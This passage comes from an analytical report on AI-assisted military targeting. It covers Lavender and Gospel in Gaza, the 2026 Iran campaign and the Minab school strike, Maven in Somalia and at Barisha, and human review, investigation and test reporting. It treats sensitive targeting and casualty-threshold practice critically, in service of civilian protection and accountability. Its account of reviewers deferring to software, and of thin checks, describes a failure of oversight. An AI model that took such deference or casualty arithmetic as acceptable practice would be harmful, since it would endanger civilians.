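6. If the reviewers disagree, the target waits for new evidence. Either of them can refuse it, and a commander who overrules a refusal must sign a written reason.

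**Every month**

7. Each reviewer works through practice cases, some with planted errors, and one session without the software.
8. The commander receives the cell's results: wrong recommendations caught, right ones rejected, and scores without the software. If the share of errors caught falls below a level set in advance, the cell stops using the tool for that task until somebody has found the cause.

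## Approving targets at speed and in large numbers

Reviewing every target near civilians twice takes time, and software can propose targets faster than people can review them. A commander then has to either attack fewer targets than the software proposes or spend less time checking each one. Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case of this choice, and the US campaign against Iran in 2026 began at an even higher rate.

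### What the approving officer has to judge

Before approving a strike, an officer must decide whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether further checking is feasible. Software can calculate part of the answer to each of these questions.

| Decision | What software can calculate | What needs a judgement of value |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target military? | How closely a person or building matches known examples, and how often such matches have been right | How sure the officer must be before risking a civilian's life |
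| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | The blast area, the chance that the building collapses, the number of people likely to be inside | How much the military advantage is worth, and how many deaths it could justify |
| Is more checking feasible? | How long a drone would take to arrive, and the chance that the target leaves first | Whether a better chance of sparing civilians is worth the delay and any danger to the force's own troops |

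Suppose a building has a 30 per cent chance of holding 20 civilians and is otherwise empty. A program can calculate an average of six deaths, the same figure as for a building certain to hold six civilians. An officer could reasonably treat the two differently, because one drone flight might show whether anyone is inside the first building. No program can calculate whether six deaths would be excessive, since that depends on whether the strike would kill an enemy cook or stop a crew about to fire rockets at a town.

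### Gospel and Lavender in use

Gospel recommends buildings to attack, while Lavender rates people. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* quoted Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, on the AI-based targeting centre that the military created in 2019. Kochavi said Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but the centre's software produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. A member of the centre's staff said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. A former intelligence officer said a person looked at each target before the attack but did not need to spend long on it.

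*Lavender*, Abraham's second investigation for the magazine, published in April 2024, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI during the war. They said the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

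One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". Because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, the only check on a suspected junior militant was to confirm that the target was a man, often from his voice. This check could catch a woman Lavender had flagged by mistake, but not a man. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

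The 90 per cent figure is best read as Lavender's precision, the share of flagged people who were affiliated with Hamas, because staff drew the sample from people it had already flagged. If they checked 300 people, the true precision was probably between 86 and 93 per cent, which would mean that 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000 people flagged were not affiliated with Hamas.

The real number could well have been higher. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the rating required for an attack, and a lower rating brings in people who resemble militants less. The checkers also tested the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which runs a civilian government as well as an armed wing. A source who worked with the data scientists said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence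 worker as a correct result.

Two of Abraham's sources said that officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 along with a senior commander. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family home. The alert could be out of date by the time of the strike. One source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved with his family before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside.

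B. defended the system as calmer than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a fair point about the ratings, but people under the same strain decided how high a rating made someone a target and how many civilians could die.

### What the Israeli military denies

The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom officers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

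Parts of this denial are hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers have said in public. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranks the results. The officer insisted that people make the final decisions. UPI (2024) doubted the distinction between a database and a target list, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

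Abraham's sources are anonymous officers, so outsiders can't easily check their accounts. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* says Gospel was unlikely to have been as sophisticated and autonomous as early reports suggested. But a crude system would not be reassuring if officers trusted it as much as Abraham's sources say they did.

### The commanders' thresholds

Later reporting points more to the limits commanders set than to the software. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, the military leadership let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars, officers had often approved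 strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit had rarely reached 10.

A second order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called this limit a precaution, but commanders removed it two days later. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. From November, the military halved the civilian limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

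The 20-civilian order came about two weeks before the army, by Abraham's account, authorised the general use of Lavender's lists. During the first five days, half of the 2,687 targets were what the military calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, according to +972 Magazine. Ratings of individual people can't explain why the military chose those targets. In the 2021 war, Israel already had software that produced 100 targets a day, yet it attacked at about the same rate as in earlier wars.

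The method for estimating civilian harm was simple too. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. Officers assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector. If 60 people lived in a building before the war and phone use in the sector has fallen by 75 per cent, the model predicts 15 civilians, which is under the limit of 20. But if phone use fell because of a power cut, all 60 might still be there, and relatives from other districts might have joined them. Kingsley reports that US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November 2023.

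The software still mattered. The air force used up much of its list of carefully researched targets within days. AI then refilled the list and let the campaign continue without interruption, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Some people familiar with the military's practices told the Post that automation had enabled the higher casualty limits, All Israel News reports. The limit determined how many civilians officers could risk in a strike, and the supply of targets helped determine how many strikes there were. With a limit of 20, a force that could find only 50 targets a year would have done much less harm.

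| Claim about Gaza | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The military used software to produce targets much faster than before | Established | The military has said so publicly |
| Officers could risk up to 20 civilians to kill a low-ranking fighter | Well supported | The Times verified the orders with officers, and the military acknowledges that its rules changed |
| Officers estimated civilian presence from phone use across a neighbourhood | Well supported | 17 soldiers and officials described it, and the military did not address questions about it |
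| Some units treated a Lavender listing as proof | Disputed | Officers told both investigations so; the military says it was not policy and that superiors would have overruled the analyst |
| Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on a target | Disputed | It rests on anonymous testimony, and other officers described stricter checks |
| Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the people it flagged | Unverified | Nobody has published the check |
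| The number of civilians who died because software flagged the wrong person | Unknown | Officers said the military rarely counted civilian deaths after a strike |

### The pace of the campaign against Iran

US forces reportedly struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Georgia Tech and NOTUS. The table compares this pace with Israel's wars in Gaza, using figures from +972 Magazine.

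| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from December 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| Gaza, to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| Iran, 2026, US forces | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. The opening day of an air campaign is usually the busiest, and planners can spend months preparing its targets. The 86 seconds therefore don't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. A force that had examined all 1,000 targets over the previous year could strike them in a day without rushing any decision. But the evidence for targets prepared in advance can be out of date, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

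Officials have described people making the largest decisions. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that senior Israeli and American officers devised a plan to hit a group of top Iranian leaders in the opening barrage. They brought the attack forward at the last minute after Israel learned that a meeting had moved from the evening of 28 February to the morning. The Pentagon says that its AI tools "amplify human judgment" and that operators and commanders remain responsible for how they use them.

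These statements cover who was in charge and who is responsible, but not how many recommendations people rejected, how long they spent on an ordinary target such as a warehouse, or how many targets software found after the first day, when the prepared list began to run out. No official figures on these points appear to be public. Without them, nobody outside the military can tell whether the reviewers in the Iran campaign had more influence than B. claimed to have had in Gaza.

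### How volume weakens a review

Reviewing more targets in the same amount of time can let more wrong ones through. In a hypothetical example, software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so 40 pass. The commander then asks for twice as many recommendations from the same software, which has the same error rate, so 200 are wrong. The same reviewer now has half as long for each target and rejects only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, so 140 pass.

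| | 1,000 recommendations | 2,000, checked as carefully | 2,000, checked in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong ones the reviewer rejects | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong targets that pass | 40 | 80 | 140 |
| Right targets that pass | 810 | 1,620 | 1,620 |
| Wrong targets as a share of all approvals | 4.7% | 4.7% | 8.0% |

When the number of recommendations doubles, wrong approvals increase by a factor of 3.5, from 40 to 140. The hurried reviewer still catches 60 mistakes, so all 100 additional mistakes get through. This would happen if a reviewer could properly examine only a fixed number of doubtful cases in a shift.

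The fall from 60 to 30 per cent is an assumption, and the real fall might be smaller or larger. A force can measure the real fall by planting errors in practice queues of different lengths. It could then cap the targets per shift at the number its reviewers can check without missing more errors than the commander will accept.

More accurate software could also make up for hurried review, but its error rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to 2.9 per cent. With 2,000 recommendations and a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of mistakes, the software could make only 57 mistakes if wrong approvals are to stay at 40.

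### Does software turn proportionality into arithmetic?

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) warns that a targeting decision may look justified because an algorithm supports it and still break the law, a concern Jessica Dorsey has also developed with Marta Bo. The legal test is whether a reasonable commander would consider the expected civilian harm excessive in the circumstances. When software estimates the deaths and a policy sets a maximum, the commander can compare the two numbers, which is quicker than weighing a particular military advantage against particular lives. As the systems work faster and propose more targets, commanders have less opportunity to notice when a decision that looks justified is unlawful.

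Abraham's sources said that in Gaza a fixed limit of 20 civilian deaths saved time and applied to every suspected junior militant, regardless of his importance. The law requires weighing expected civilian deaths against the military advantage, and nobody is doing that if the same number is acceptable for any fighter. The IDF says it assesses proportionality individually for each target.

One objection is that militaries were using numbers to judge proportionality long before they had AI. US forces set "non-combatant casualty values", the numbers of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. A US general told a defence magazine that the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden but typically zero for a low-level commander in the war against Islamic State. Dorsey accepts that AI continues an older trend but argues that it makes the trend worse. But if human orders can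 turn proportionality into arithmetic without machine learning, changing the software alone won't reverse the trend.

Limits on civilian deaths, and estimates of them, can also help protect civilians. B. said that when the limit for a strike on a junior militant dropped to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was at home. A commander who refused to look at any estimate could hardly judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

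The argument is therefore strongest against a casualty threshold below which strikes count as approved. A threshold above which a more senior officer must decide is much easier to defend, as long as strikes below it are not automatically approved. A force could require the officer to write down the specific advantage expected from each strike before seeing the casualty estimate. An officer who can only write "member of Hamas" for hundreds of targets in a row is probably not weighing that advantage against the expected casualties.

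### Does a larger supply of targets erode restraint?

Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany argue that even if every AI recommendation were right and each strike proportionate, the total destruction could be far greater than in any earlier war. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Forces have usually attacked far fewer than they were allowed to, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they couldn't find more. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, about 180 times the rate.

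Some evidence suggests that a shortage of targets did limit attacks. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value after attacking 100 to 200 a day for a few weeks or less. In the later war, one of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Another said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped mainly to save bombs, which suggests that after software removed the shortage of targets, a shortage of bombs became the limit.

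A state determined to bomb widely might do so anyway, which Shereshevsky treats as an open question that needs more research. Israel's attacks on high-rises in the first days of the war suggest that it would have caused great destruction even without rating individuals. But commanders who ran out of researched targets would then have had to stop, wait or openly attack places they knew little about, and any of these would have been harder to defend than working through a list.

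Attacking more lawful targets could bring a faster victory and save lives on both sides, as a commander might argue, but this depends on the targets. Destroying 500 rocket launchers might shorten a war, while bombing the homes of 500 junior fighters may do little to end it. B. thought the bereaved families would make it easier for Hamas to recruit.

Shereshevsky and Shany discuss two possible limits on strikes assisted by these systems. One would presume a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, and the other would allow strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high-value, and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. Dorsey warns against relying on a number, as the first limit does. The limit is compatible with that warning if the threshold is used only to forbid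 strikes, so that an officer must still weigh any harm that falls below it. A more serious difficulty is deciding which strikes software has assisted, because a force could have an analyst re-enter the target by hand.

### When better information spares civilians

The Israeli military says that Gospel helps it find the enemy while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Dorsey accepts that such tools can help prevent violations of the law, and RUSI notes that machine learning could in theory give analysts a much more accurate picture of a target. However, RUSI's analysis of Gaza suggests that the Israeli military used the technology mainly for speed.

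Some Israeli officers used technology to protect civilians. Kingsley describes officers who hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or traced the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Officers said they often lacked the time for this when the target was a low-ranking militant. If each trace took two hours, about 70 analysts working 12 hours a day could have attempted one for all 15,000 targets of the first 35 days. Power cuts would have defeated some of these attempts, and the analysts had other work. Still, the estimate suggests that the shortage of time resulted partly from decisions about how many targets to attack and how to use staff.

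The same tool can also serve opposite purposes. "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a man had come home to his family, but software that tracks a phone could equally alert them when he had left the house and was alone on a road.

If commanders wait until fewer civilians are near a target, the target may escape. In 2014 the Israeli military phoned two neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before destroying it. Everyone survived, including al-Najjar. In October 2023 the military bombed without warning the building where he was visiting relatives, killing him and 20 members of his extended family. Better tracking might have let the military kill him and spare his relatives, but only if its commanders had been willing to wait.

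## Investigating wrong strikes and civilian harm

After a strike kills civilians, investigators have to find out where the process failed, because many people and several programs usually handle a target before anyone attacks it. The software may have given wrong advice, a database entry may have been out of date, or everyone may have assumed that somebody else was checking, and these failures need different remedies. Public debate often focuses on the broader question of whether a person or the AI was to blame.

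### Four questions and the records they need

| Question | Records needed | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system show? | A copy of the screen, the software version, any warnings, and the database entries as they stood that day | Whether the software gave wrong advice, gave none, or gave a warning that somebody closed |
| What did the person know? | A log of the documents they opened and for how long, and their note of reasons | Whether they judged the target or only approved it |
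| Who could have stopped the strike? | The names of everyone who handled the target, with times, powers and any objections | Whether the checks were independent, and whether anyone skipped one |
| What would have happened without the software? | The origin of the target, older versions of the target list, and a replay of the case | Whether the same strike would probably have happened anyway |

Staff will naturally correct a wrong database entry after a strike, and unless somebody saved the old version, the investigator can no longer see what the officers saw.

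The last question, whether the software made the difference, is the hardest because investigators can't observe what would have happened without it. The nearest substitute is a replay, in which the investigator restores the files and software as they were on the day, mixes the case in with ordinary ones, and gives them to teams who don't know the outcome. Suppose 16 of 20 teams using the software approve the wrong target, compared with 8 of 20 without it. No more than about 8 of the 16 mistakes would then have happened anyway, so the chance that the software made the difference in the real case is at least roughly one in two. A replay works badly for a famous strike, because the teams will recognise it.

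The US military may not keep even the most basic of these records. In February 2024, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later acknowledged killing him unintentionally. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Jessica Dorsey replied, in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, that a state has a responsibility to know this. Without a record of the software that contributed to a strike, investigators can't begin on the first question, and nobody can compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't.

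### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood in Minab, in southern Iran, on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. US databases had listed the site as military for years. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings of Bloomberg's September investigation. Walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

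An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who develop targets. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and that the images they used were seven years old.

If the reported age is right, the images date from about 2019, after the walls and playground markings had appeared, and a careful analyst might have recognised a school in them. The images' age therefore can't fully explain the mistake. The images may have lacked detail, or the reviewers may have checked only that the buildings were still standing.

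Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound was probably a deliberate target. It would have come from a list that Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did.

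It is also unclear whether anyone requested vetting, the optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Bloomberg's sources said that no official responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. No public account appears to name the officer who approved the target or explain what that officer checked.

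On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds while children were in class. The Business Standard's analysis of satellite images found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. This suggests that planners targeted several points in the compound and treated the school as part of it.

Counts of the dead vary by source. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that doctors at the local hospital estimated that day they had at least 108 bodies and cautioned that this was probably too low. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and The Express Tribune (2026) reported Tehran's figure of more than 175.

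Later counts are lower than Tehran's. Minab's prosecutor put the death toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Airwars, which also tries to identify each victim, listed at least 157 killed and 95 wounded as of October.

A figure close to 157 is the best supported, because the later counts nearly agree and their compilers had months to remove duplicates. However, the counts may share some sources, and the blasts left many remains unrecognisable. The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) and other news reports give a figure of at least 178, but it covers two strikes.

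### What the official inquiries have found

Erfan reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By 5 March, US military investigators believed that American forces had probably carried out the strike. President Trump nevertheless suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no official offered evidence for this.

The military opened a formal investigation that month and assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April, according to Egypt Independent. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported a delay to a related review of the intelligence. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the main report until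 after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the possibility that the US hit the school by accident while attacking the base next door, and thought it had targeted the school building intentionally.

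Despite the word "intentionally", the mission's finding seems compatible with planners who mistook the school for part of the base. A missile can hit exactly the building its planners chose even if they are wrong about what the building is, and an indiscriminate attack is a different crime from deliberately attacking civilians. Such a mistake wouldn't excuse the planners, because the law required them to do what was feasible to verify the target.

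"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so its finding can't show what the officers saw on their screens or who could have stopped the strike.

### Human error or a chain of failures

Less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make this error.

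Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg in September that three failures had compounded one another: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and over-reliance on AI under time pressure. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

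The two accounts agree that the intelligence was wrong before any software used it, but they differ on why nobody caught the mistake. The earlier account is incomplete, because one analyst did catch it in 2019 and the organisation had no way of passing on the analyst's note. "Human error" is a poor description of that failure if it suggests that an individual was careless.

The September account comes from people closer to the evidence, but they are also anonymous, and an official may find it easier to criticise a supplier's software than a colleague's review. Erfan's headline has the Pentagon blaming AI, but in the findings Erfan summarises, reliance on AI was one cause among several.

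If CENTCOM staff did expect Maven to warn them, they made an error of omission by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the entry was sound. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven may have worked as designed. In that case, any staff who expected a warning relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility, and apparently nobody had told them.

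Other reports say that before the strike, commanders ignored automatic warnings about old entries. Both accounts could be true if the warnings came from a database and Maven did not display them. A saved copy of the screens would show whether it did.

The judgements below about which changes would have saved the school are rough inferences from the public evidence, not findings of any inquiry.

| Change | Would it have saved the school? | Reason |
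|---|---|---|
| The analyst's note reaches the target database | Very probably | Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school comes off the target list |
| Reviewers compare recent images with older ones | Probably | The walls, entrances and playground markings were visible |
| A fully staffed civilian-harm team checks the site | Possibly | The team could have found the school's website, but only if it had reached this target |
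| Reviewers have more time for the same review | Doubtful | Staff had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry |
| Planners work without Maven | Unknown | A list made by hand would have contained the same entry, but a slower campaign might have left more time for other checks |

Maven's role depends partly on how the compound got onto the target list for the first day. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Albergotti writes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not known fixed sites. Planners may therefore have taken the compound straight from the old list. Even if Maven suggested it, the software may only have repeated a mistake that people had left in the database. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that old location data can cause a wrong strike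 without machine learning.

So Minab offers some evidence, though second-hand, that staff relied on software for a check it wasn't doing, but not good evidence that AI chose a school as a target.

### Cuts to civilian protection

Before the strike, under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon dismantled most of its units for reducing civilian harm and cut their staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, according to Erfan. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one.

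A simple estimate shows how that cut could have affected target checks. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to compare a target with a recent image, a public map and local business listings. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours, which is 50 hours each for ten people or more than twelve weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. A team of ten could have checked the whole first day's list in the weeks before the war, while one person could only have checked a sample. This doesn't prove that a team of ten would have found the school, because nobody has published how many targets the team examined before the cut or what it looked for.

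*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant could help a small team sort through reports of harm, but it could also repeat the error that led to a wrong strike. For example, if a military database listed a clinic as a barracks, an assistant that checks the same database will find no clinic, and a claim that the strike hit one may look unfounded. Investigators should check that the assistant draws on witness accounts, hospital records and recent images as well as the military's own files.

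### Changes to Maven and target review

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. The additions show that Palantir considered such a check technically possible, but they don't prove that Maven was at fault before, since companies often improve products that worked as intended.

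The new check will help only if people keep examining the targets it has not flagged. Otherwise they could repeat the error of omission that some CENTCOM staff reportedly made with Minab.

Testers could replay the Minab entry as it stood on 27 February and see whether the new version flags it. That test would be too easy on its own, because the developers know the case. Testers should include other outdated entries that the developers have never seen, and count how often the tool flags valid targets. They should also check which databases the tool can search, because it could miss a note like the one the analyst left in 2019 if it can't read the system where that note was stored.

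The Decoder also reports that the Pentagon announced an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Pentagon does not appear to have made vetting compulsory or announced a limit on how old the evidence can be. Such rules might help as much as new software and would be easier to inspect. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a moribund career field in which it was already hard to find people in 2017, so a compulsory check would need new staff as well.

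### Somalia before and after Maven

Determining whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common requires comparing many strikes. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) attempts this for Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version published by Airwars, the military introduced it at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed.

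Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
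|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose by 54, and most of that rise reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for about 35 of the extra deaths. The other 19 or so reflect more deaths per strike.

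The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weak. The rates of one in 7 and one in 5 correspond to about 9 of the earlier strikes and about 31 of the later ones. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.25). The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance.

The main difficulty is that the rules also changed. In March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the limits on strikes in Somalia by designating part of the country an "area of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2020). Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. All of these changes could have increased both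 strikes and civilian deaths without any AI.

The dates also complicate the comparison, because the last nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules. Comparing the two periods therefore can't isolate the effect of either the rules or Maven. A better analysis would use three periods: strict rules without Maven until March 2017, looser rules without Maven until December, and looser rules with Maven after that. If strikes per month jumped in the spring of 2017 and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. If they jumped again after December, Maven would be a more plausible cause, although a change in the fighting could have the same effect.

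Adjusting for the number of strikes would not solve the problem either, because one purpose of Maven is to find more targets faster. If it succeeded, the extra strikes were part of its effect, and an analyst who looked only at deaths per strike would miss them.

Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed to the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the analysis calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample. It concludes more cautiously that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to Palantir, which told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. But the same records don't show that Maven increased harm, although the headline suggests that it did.

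Maven's technical record is inconclusive. Katrina Manson reports in her book that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. They may have worked better in Somalia, because engineers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which suggests that people may have checked the results less strictly there.

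Official figures can't replace Airwars' counts. In early 2020, US Africa Command said that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018. Its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but it acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year. Airwars relies on reports from people near a strike, so its counts may include false claims and miss deaths in places that journalists can't reach. Better reporting after 2017 could also account for part of the rise.

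### The vehicle at Barisha

Software was more directly linked to harm in an earlier strike. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it.

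A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

In this case the software probably did make a difference. Without it, the commander would have had no reason to attack the vehicle unless someone else had noticed it. The public account doesn't rule out that an observer would have spotted it a minute later.

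But the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was treating the people inside as a threat, and a detector can't judge whether people are a threat. A more accurate detector would have detected the vehicle too. A second look at where the vehicle had come from and where it was heading might have saved the men, if the commander had time for one during a raid.

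The detection at Barisha would count as a success in Maven's test scores. To learn why the detection led to an attack, an investigator would need the video, the message that passed the detection to the commander, and a record of what else the commander knew about the vehicle.

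## Reporting test results to officials and the public

Most people who decide whether a force may use a system never read its test report and depend on what others tell them about it. A defence secretary who saw only a test score that counted Barisha as a success, for example, might conclude that the software had found an enemy there.

### How a result changes as people pass it on

In a hypothetical test in May 2026, a developer gives version 4 of a detector 1,000 satellite images, of which 200 show military trucks. The detector flags 160 of the 200, misses 40, and wrongly flags 60 of the other 800. It is right about 900 images, so the developer calls it 90 per cent accurate. But more than one in four of its flags are wrong (60 of 220), and in snow it is right about only 55 images in 100.

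Analysts then check the flagged images. They reject 36 of the 60 false alarms and pass the other 24. They also reject 8 of the 160 correct flags.

| Who tells whom | What they say | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to operator | "90% accurate, weaker in snow" | The separate counts of missed trucks and false alarms, and the margin of error |
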